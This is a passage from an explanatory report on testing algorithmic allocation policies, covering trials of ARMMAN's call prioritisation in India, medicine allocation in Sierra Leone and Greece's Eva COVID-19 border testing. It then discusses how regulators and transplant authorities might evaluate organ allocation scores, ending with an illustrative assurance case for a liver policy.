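| Reduction compared with no calls | | 5.2% (p = 0.74) | 32.0% (p = 0.044) |

The clearest test of the ranking compares the two groups that received equal numbers of calls. The Whittle group lost 28.3% fewer weeks of listening than the other group, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098). The absolute gain was also modest, with roughly 1,600 calls saving 622 weeks of listening, or about 0.4 weeks per call within the trial.

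A trial of this size can still give a noisy estimate because about 80% of the women in each group never received a call, and chance changes in their listening obscure the effect on the rest. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* reduces this noise by finding women who would have been treated the same in either group and averaging their outcomes across both. This raised the estimate from 622 to 815 weeks.

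A later trial compared two ways of training the predictions. The "two-stage" version learned to predict listening as accurately as possible, and the program then computed the index. The "decision-focused" version adjusted its predictions to maximise the listening that the resulting calls would produce, as estimated from past records by off-policy evaluation. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that each version chose 300 women a week for six weeks from a group of 3,000. The two-stage version reduced the drop in listening by 10% and the decision-focused version by 31%, compared with a third group that got no such calls. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

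The two-stage result is surprisingly low, given that an earlier system of the same general kind achieved 32% while calling a much smaller share of its group. Differences in the models or the women, or chance, could explain this, so it is hard to say how much of the later gap came from the training method.

ARMMAN put the system, named SAHELI, into regular use in April 2022. It had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025.

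### Whether more listening improved health

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the calls changed what mothers knew and did. They randomised 34,453 women who had enrolled over three months. In the control group, they ran the program without making the calls, to identify the women it would have chosen. Interviewers who didn't know which group each woman was in then asked 23 questions. The table shows the three results the paper highlights, for women who enrolled in the first two months.

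| Answer counted as correct | Control | Called | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

This is weak evidence of better health. About one of the 23 questions would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and the result for iron doesn't pass it. Women who enrolled in the third month showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to these women already listening more. The question with the smallest p-value may not measure knowledge. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew their baby's weight, but the scoring counted only 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lighter baby got no credit.

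The comparison also departs from the randomisation, because the called group includes only the 3,469 of 4,495 selected women who answered the health worker's call, while the control group includes women who might not have answered if called. Women who answer the phone may be more likely to take their tablets. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers included every woman selected for a call, whether or not she answered, and its results were inconclusive.

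A trial of a similar message service, Kilkari, suggests that a modest increase in listening would have at most a small effect on health, because the messages themselves may change few habits. LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, randomised 5,095 women to receive Kilkari's messages or none. They found no significant effect on exclusive breastfeeding (relative risk 1.04, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.23), though use of reversible contraception rose by 3.7 percentage points.

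### Dividing medicines among clinics in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone provides free medicines to pregnant women and children under five but delivers them to clinics only once a quarter. Until 2023, officials largely used a spreadsheet to divide the stock among 16 districts, which then supplied their own clinics. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. Some clinics ran out while others had too much.

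Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, replaced the spreadsheet with a program that works as follows:

1. It collects each clinic's monthly use of the medicines and supplies, and the amount in the central warehouses. It leaves out months in which a clinic ran out, because use then understates need.
2. It fits one model to many clinics and products together, so that a seasonal pattern seen at well-documented clinics can improve forecasts for others.
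3. It pulls the forecasts for poorly documented clinics towards an estimate based on the local population.
4. It draws many possible levels of demand for each clinic and finds the division of stock that leaves the least demand unmet on average.
5. Officials review the result and can change it.

The second step differs from ordinary forecasting, which treats an error at one clinic like an equal error at any other. If a clinic needs 100 tablets and already has 500, it makes no difference whether the model predicts 100 or 200. For a clinic with no stock, predicting 50 too few can leave patients without 50 tablets they need. Chung and colleagues therefore train an ordinary model first, use it to allocate past stock, and note which clinics would have run short. They then train the model again to minimise

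sum of weight × (predicted demand − recorded demand)²

The weight is 1 + c for clinics that would have run short and c for the rest, where c is a constant. This decision-aware model may forecast less accurately on average but still produce a better allocation.

In a test on held-out historical data, the system left 98% less demand unmet than the spreadsheet and 27% less than allocating by population. It left only 5% less than the same system with ordinary training, so decision-aware training added little. These figures imply that allocating by population would have eliminated about 97% of the spreadsheet's unmet demand on its own.

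### The trial in five districts

The government introduced the program in mid-2023 in five randomly selected districts. It had already fixed the supplies for the other 11 districts, so the program could not improve results in the five by diverting medicines from the others. Officials followed the program's recommendations closely.

Chung and colleagues compared 312 clinics using the program in the five districts with 746 clinics elsewhere. They weighted the comparison clinics to match the earlier trend in the clinics using the program, then measured how far the two groups diverged. Patients used 19% more of the allocated products than expected. The published coefficient and standard error imply a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 34%.

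The true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error, which treats clinics as separate units. The government randomised only districts, and clinics in the same district share roads, managers and outbreaks. One could check the result by repeating the analysis for each of the 4,368 ways of choosing five districts from 16 and counting how often a gain this large appears. The five districts also received whatever stock was left after the others' share had been fixed. If that remainder was unusually large, use would have risen however it was divided.

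Chung and colleagues partly addressed the first concern by also comparing the allocated products with about 25 others that the government distributed by a different method. A local event such as an outbreak or a road closure would probably have affected both sets of products. This comparison showed an 18% increase. Clinics that had previously run out of stock gained 32%, while small clinics gained an insignificant 10%.

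The field result also shows that the historical test would have been a poor forecast. If 42% of need had gone unmet, cutting unmet need by 98% would have raised use by about 70%. The figures are only loosely comparable, though, because requests can overstate need and the historical test assumed low stocks.

The government extended the program nationwide in the third quarter of 2023, covering an estimated 2 million women and children at a server cost of $30 a month. It allocated nothing in the fourth quarter because donors had not supplied enough medicine. The study measured the use of medicines and did not follow patients' health.

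### Choosing travellers to test in Greece

Hamsa Bastani, who co-led the work in Sierra Leone, had earlier helped build Eva, a system that chose which travellers Greece tested for COVID-19. In summer 2020, the country could test about 17% of the estimated 41,830 households that arrived or passed through each day, according to Medical Xpress (2021). *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes how Eva used those tests to look for infected people without symptoms.

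Eva grouped travellers by country, region, age and sex, estimated each group's infection rate from recent results, and used the estimates to assign the next tests. Because the virus was new, there was no long record on which to test the system beforehand, so most of the learning happened during use. Penn ASSET's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* describes the main difficulty as a feedback loop, in which the choice of travellers to test determines the data available for later decisions.

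Eva reserved some tests for travellers about whom it had little data, as Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) explains. These exploratory tests may find fewer infections on the day but can reveal a new outbreak sooner. Suppose 1,000 tests in one group have found five infections, and 20 tests in another have found none. Even if 10% of the second group were infected, 20 tests would find no cases about one time in eight. A program that always chose the group with the highest known rate might never detect those infections.

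Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on epidemiological figures. Both comparisons are modelled, because Greece didn't run the alternatives alongside Eva. Reweighting Eva's results gives an estimate of the random-testing figure, as in this invented example with 10,000 tests.

| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Total |
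|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrivals | 90% | 10% | |
| Tests under Eva | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Infections found | 14 | 60 | 74 |
| Tests if random | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Infections expected if random | 14 × 9/7 = 18 | 60 × 1/3 = 20 | 38 |

Eva would have found 1.9 times as many here. This is an easy case of off-policy evaluation, because there is one decision per traveller and some people were tested in every group. The estimate still assumes that the people tested in each group were typical of that group.

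Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October 2020. Its estimates also informed Greek travel rules for different countries (described in INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*). Bastani then released the code so that other countries could adapt it.

### Why these policies were easier to test

ARMMAN chose women every week and knew within another week whether they were listening. Greece got test results quickly enough to redirect later tests, and Sierra Leone could adjust its deliveries the next quarter. Most mistakes were also reversible. A health worker who misses a mother one week can call her the next. An infected traveller whom Eva missed could spread the virus, but random testing would usually have missed that person too.

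It also mattered that the groups didn't compete for the same resources. Each group of mothers had its own 225 calls, and Sierra Leone set aside the comparison districts' medicines in advance. Patients waiting for organs, however, share one supply, and splitting it would make good matches harder to find, especially for patients who match few donors. Survival after a transplant also takes years to measure, and correcting the policy later can't help patients who have already died waiting.

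### Designs that could carry over to organs

**Staggered introduction.** A transplant authority could switch regions to a new score in random order. If the United States had introduced its 2023 lung score this way, monitoring could have revealed the harm to type O patients while most regions still used the old rules. The design works best where organs stay within a region, as many DCD livers do in the UK, because with wide sharing a region's new policy would affect patients in neighbouring regions. The UK also has only seven liver centres, so there would be few units to compare.

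The main ethical objection is that equally ill patients would face different rules depending on where they live. That difference is hard to defend if the authority already has good evidence that one rule saves more lives. If the authority is unsure, a random order is at least as fair as starting with whichever centres are ready first.

Such a trial could, as in India, run the new policy in the comparison group without acting on it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) discusses how to evaluate trials of policies that rank people. Comparing the patients the new score favours in regions that use it with those it would have favoured in the other regions would show its effect on them more clearly than an average over the whole list. The authority would still need that average, because it includes the patients who lost organs to those the score favours.

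The software could choose at random between the old and new scores each time a donor became available. Patients everywhere would face the same odds, which removes the geographical objection. Researchers could compare recipients, but they would struggle to attribute deaths on the waiting list to either score, because a patient passed over under one score could receive the next organ under the other. Someone near death could also lose an organ because of the draw, and patients can't opt out of an allocation rule as easily as they could decline a drug trial.

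When two patients' scores differ by less than the model's error, the software could break the tie at random and record what happens to both. This has some precedent, as UK liver allocation already uses a random draw to choose between two lists. Doctors' unrecorded judgements would not affect the resulting data, but the data would accumulate slowly. If 90% of those who win the draw survive a year and 85% of those who lose do, it would take about 680 draws to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would last 12 years if one in ten of the UK's roughly 560 DBD livers a year produced a near-tie. The difference would be smaller if some losers soon received another liver.

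True ties raise few objections, although some patients may feel that whoever has waited longer should get priority. Widening the margin would speed up the trial but would sometimes mean passing over a patient who is sicker according to the score.

**Exploration.** Applied to transplants, Eva's approach would mean giving some organs to kinds of patients who have rarely received them, to learn how they fare. This would address the lack of overlap that weakens every model fitted to transplant records. It is also the hardest design to justify, because an exploratory transplant uses an organ that another patient was expected to benefit from more, while an exploratory virus test is only a small burden on the traveller.

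## What regulators and transplant authorities require before use

US law allows regional trials of allocation policies, though neither MELD 3.0 nor the 2023 lung score had one. Under the Final Rule, the federal regulation that governs the OPTN, the network may run experimental allocation policies for a limited time if each has a research design and a plan for collecting and analysing data. Anyone who objects can appeal to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. But the OPTN doesn't have to run a trial before it changes a national policy. It ordinarily needs a forecast, a public consultation and a vote.

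### The US route to a new organ policy

A new policy usually goes through these steps:

1. An OPTN committee starts a project and votes to ask the registry for a simulation.
2. Registry staff write up the request, which OPTN staff and HRSA must approve, and then an analysis plan.
3. The registry simulates each proposed policy and a historical baseline, usually ten times each, and reports to the committee.
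4. The committee publishes a proposal for public comment, sometimes after an earlier round of feedback. OPTN's *Establish Comprehensive Multi-Organ Allocation Policy* (2025), for example, followed a request for feedback that January.
5. The OPTN's board votes. Policies meant to bind hospitals then go to the Secretary for final approval, according to the Organ Donation Alliance.
6. The OPTN monitors the results. After the type O correction for lungs, it reported at three months and planned annual reports for three years, as HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains.

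Pyke and colleagues estimate that the simulation work takes up to 14 weeks, not counting the time needed to prepare the data and models. The OPTN can act faster through an emergency procedure, as it did with the lung weights in 2025.

Section 121.8 of the rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, sets the binding requirements. Policies must rest on sound medical judgment, make the best use of donated organs and avoid futile transplants. They may depend on where a patient lives only as far as those aims require.

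The section also requires policies to rank patients from most to least medically urgent, consistent with the rule's other aims. This evidently allows other factors to count, since the lung score gives survival after a transplant as much weight as survival without one. But a heart policy that ranked patients only by predicted gain would need a legal argument as well as a good simulation. Every policy must also leave centres free to refuse an organ, so the OPTN could not impose the universal acceptance that some of the heart simulations assume.

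For any proposed change, the OPTN must state how much improvement it projects. It must also send the Secretary any supporting material the Secretary requires, which can include simulation results. The section sets no accuracy standard for the projection, so the 2021 lung forecast could meet this requirement despite its blood-type error.

The registry's own checks go further than the law. For every newly coded policy, staff now run a standard report that covers, among other things, how the program handles blood types. Pyke and colleagues also warn against confusing the rules that screen patients out with the rules that place them in a tier when moving from tiers to a points score. In a tiered system, an incompatible patient may belong to no tier and so never get an offer. A points score has no tiers, so the program needs a separate rule to screen out incompatible patients. This confusion may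 explain why the lung simulation gave type O patients incompatible lungs only under the new score.

### Whether a score is a medical device in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The statute is binding and the guidance is not. Software qualifies for the exclusion only if it meets all four of these conditions:

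- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a stream of monitor readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

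The FDA considers the last condition unmet whenever the decision is critical and time-sensitive, because people in a hurry rely too much on automated suggestions. Several of the FDA's examples resemble the systems described in earlier sections.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
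| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Device |
| Uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major centre | Device |
| Detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm | Device |

On this reading, a program like the AI Clinician, which recommends specific doses for unstable patients, would almost certainly be a medical device. So would software that recommends which patients should get an intensive care unit's last ventilators.

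The guidance does not address national organ scores, so it is unclear whether they count as devices. A surgeon who has an hour to answer an offer can't check the survival models behind the ranking, so a score would probably fail the last condition. It would then lose the exclusion, but it would count as a device only if it also met the general definition, which covers products intended for diagnosing or treating disease. One can argue that it doesn't, because a ranking determines whose turn it is and leaves the treatment decision to the surgeon. In practice, US organ scores have gone through the OPTN's process.

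The distinction could produce odd results. If a company sold a national score's survival model to hospitals to advise surgeons during that hour, FDA would probably treat it as a device, even though the model affects far more patients when it is used to set the national ranking.

### Approval in the UK

The UK's Liver Advisory Group writes the policy for offering livers. A clinical audit, risk and effectiveness group within NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) approves the policy and is responsible for reviewing it every year, a role it took over from a dedicated policy review committee that closed in 2020. NHSBT has also discussed the principles behind its policies with patient groups at annual meetings. Its account of how the liver policy is developed does not specify any evidence that a proposed change must include, such as the projected improvement that US law requires.

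The UK also has binding device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. The regulations cover software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. Whether they cover the TBS is uncertain, both for the same reason as in the United States and because NHSBT runs the score itself and doesn't supply it as a product. A company selling triage software to hospitals would find it much harder to argue that the regulations don't apply.

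In England, health software also has to meet two NHS clinical safety standards, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each must appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case. This process is suited to catching failures such as the untested change that disrupted the liver scheme for eight days in 2019. It would be less likely to catch the five-year cap, which the software applied as designed, unless someone had listed "ranks younger patients too low" as a hazard.

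The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments, and public bodies that deal directly with the public, to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people. The record appears in a register on GOV.UK and describes the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and publishing a record does not mean the tool has been approved. A clear public entry might still have helped Sarah Meredith, who learned only by accident that the liver score existed.

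### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is binding, but its main obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the European Parliament and Council enacted it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| High-risk system | Obligations apply |
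|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products listed in Annex I, including medical devices that need outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Developers of a learned score may refit it every few years, and the third row leaves unclear whether new coefficients alone would count as a significant change in design.

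In May 2026 the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets these categories. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that hospital software that prioritises emergency department patients would be high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment, whereas software that manages appointments would not. A triage tool that also gives clinical guidance about individual patients will probably count as a medical device and have to satisfy both the medical device rules and the rules for high-risk AI.

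A system stays in the high-risk category even if a doctor reviews its output, because human oversight is one of the obligations for high-risk systems. Under the FDA's approach, by contrast, software can fall outside device regulation altogether if a doctor can check its reasoning.

It is less clear how the high-risk categories in Annex III of the EU AI Act apply to organ allocation. Annex III covers emergency triage, but ranking patients for elective liver transplants is not clearly triage of that kind. It also covers AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, and a court might apply that to a waiting list. The European Society for Organ Transplantation expects most AI in its field to fall under the device rules. In its position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), the society predicts that these systems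 will be high-risk "with rare exceptions". It also notes that regulators approve AI devices as fixed versions and have no settled way to oversee a model that keeps learning after approval.

The Act may not cover some scores. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, so a published formula that anyone can copy into a spreadsheet may not qualify, while a neural network doing the same job would. Two scores that made the same mistake about cancer patients could therefore be subject to different legal requirements, even though finding the mistake would require the same evidence.

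### What research standards test

These laws leave most details of testing to experts. Researchers have written standards for several stages of the work, but these are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them. The European transplant society recommends three of the standards in the table (TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI).

| Standard or method | What it asks for | What it can test |
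|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | A 27-item report on how developers built and tested a prediction model, whether a regression or machine learning | Predictor |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | A reader's assessment of bias in the choice of participants, inputs, outcome and analysis | Predictor |
| Silent trial | Predictions on live cases, hidden from the people providing care | Predictor and software |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | A report on early, small-scale use, including how users responded and what went wrong | Predictor together with its users |
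| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Fourteen additions to the standard report of a randomised trial | Policy, if the trial assigns whole policies |

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI would have helped with the UK liver score. Under TRIPOD+AI, developers should publish enough of the model for others to calculate its predictions. Readers of NHSBT's 2021 paper could not do this because the age coefficient was rounded. A PROBAST+AI assessment would have raised concerns about the small number of transplants used to build the original cancer model. But a model with excellent predictions could meet both standards and still rank patients unfairly, because neither standard covers what happens when patients compete for organs.

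*The way forward*, a chapter on the future of organ allocation research, argues that the field focuses too narrowly on improving survival models. It lists 13 scores that researchers have proposed for liver patients, mostly refinements of MELD, and notes that few are in use.

Silent trials have a good record of exposing faulty predictors. Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran one in Toronto on a model that used ultrasound to detect blocked kidneys in infants. The model's discrimination fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than chance. They traced the failure to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, discrimination recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. Retrospective testing had missed these problems, and no child's care depended on the faulty version.

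A silent trial of an allocation policy is harder to interpret because the waiting list still follows the old rule. Suppose a new score ranks one patient first for 12 livers in a month, but the old score sends all 12 to other people. Under the new policy, she would probably have accepted one of the first livers and left the list. The silent record instead ranks her first 12 times, which greatly exaggerates how many livers would go to patients like her. To correct for this, an analyst has to remove her after a simulated acceptance, which turns the silent trial into a simulation with its own acceptance model.

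### An assurance case for an imagined liver policy

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. It starts with a claim about a particular use and divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. The case below is based on existing requirements and the failures described in earlier sections. No authority has adopted it.

Suppose the OPTN is considering a learned policy that ranks adults for each liver by transplant benefit over ten years. Emergency patients keep their present priority. The top claim is:

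*For the next 12 months, version 1 of this policy can be expected to give patients more years of life than MELD 3.0 without increasing deaths on the waiting list, and no group will lose more transplants than the committee agreed in advance.*

The claim applies to one version of the policy and one period, so refitting the policy or changing perfusion practice would require a new case for its use. Making the claim also means accepting that some groups will receive fewer transplants.

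| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Required by the Final Rule? |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective:** the score pursues results that patients and the public accept | Public comment on forecast results; the same patients ranked with five-year, ten-year and lifetime horizons | Public comment, ordinarily; comparing horizons, no |
| **Data:** the predictions fit today's patients and livers | Calibration in the latest year, by donor type and perfusion; a correction for patients who left the list for a transplant | No specific test |
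| **Simulator:** the forecast is accurate enough for this decision | A test on an earlier policy change, using models fitted only to data from before it; a separate model to grade outcomes | Projected improvement, yes; simulation, if the Secretary asks; validation, no (registry practice) |
| **Subgroups:** no group loses more than agreed | Forecast transplants by age, sex, blood type, diagnosis and height; pairs of invented patients who differ in one fact | Data by urgency status, centre and region, yes; the tests listed here, no |
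| **Software:** the live program follows the written policy | Past match runs replayed on the new program, with every difference explained; a three-month silent trial | No specific test |
| **Monitoring:** the OPTN will detect harm and act on it | Monthly results by group, with published limits; the old score kept ready | Performance indicators and periodic review, yes; limits that trigger a stop, no |

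In England, the NHS safety standards would also require a hazard log and a safety case, which would cover much of the software row. If EU law classed the policy as high-risk, its developers would eventually have to give regulators documentation on data governance and human oversight. Neither set of requirements would replace the simulator and subgroup tests.

Evidence that a learned policy adds years of life would be the weakest part of the case for using it, because the gain would take ten years to observe. The Final Rule permits, but doesn't require, a time-limited regional experiment, which could at least measure transplants and waiting-list deaths before a national launch.

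The committee should stop the project before launch if the simulator or the silent trial shows any transplant between incompatible blood types that the policy doesn't expressly allow. It should also stop the project if a result reverses when outcomes are scored with a different model, or if the simulator, tested on the earlier policy change, predicts the wrong direction of change for a large group.

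After launch, the choice of measure determines how quickly monitoring can detect harm. In the first three months of the 2023 lung score, the number of type O transplants fell by less than two standard errors, so a cautious limit on the count would not have been crossed. But type O patients' *share* of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. With about 260 transplants a month, the standard error of a monthly share is

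√(0.458 × 0.542 / 260) = 3.1 percentage points

A limit three standard errors below the old share would have been 36.5% after one month and 39.2% after two months of combined data. If the share was about 35.4% throughout, the data would more likely than not have crossed the limit in the first month, and almost certainly by the end of the second, more than four months before the OPTN's correction took effect. A committee that checked 20 groups every month against limits this strict would get about one false alarm every three years.

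Deaths reveal problems more slowly. If the committee expected 100 deaths a month on the waiting list and set a limit of three standard errors, after six months it could detect only a rise of about 12% or more. So it should also track how sick patients are when they receive a liver, since type O lung patients became sicker before their transplant numbers recovered.

If a limit is crossed, the country should return to the old score within days, without a new board vote. This requires the board to approve the limits and the reversal together with the policy, and the software to keep calculating both scores. A reversal also affects patients who moved up the list under the new policy. When the OPTN revises a policy, the Final Rule requires it to consider treating people already on the list no less favourably than under the old policy. The committee should decide before launch how that would apply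 to a reversal, because nobody will have time to do so once a limit has been crossed.
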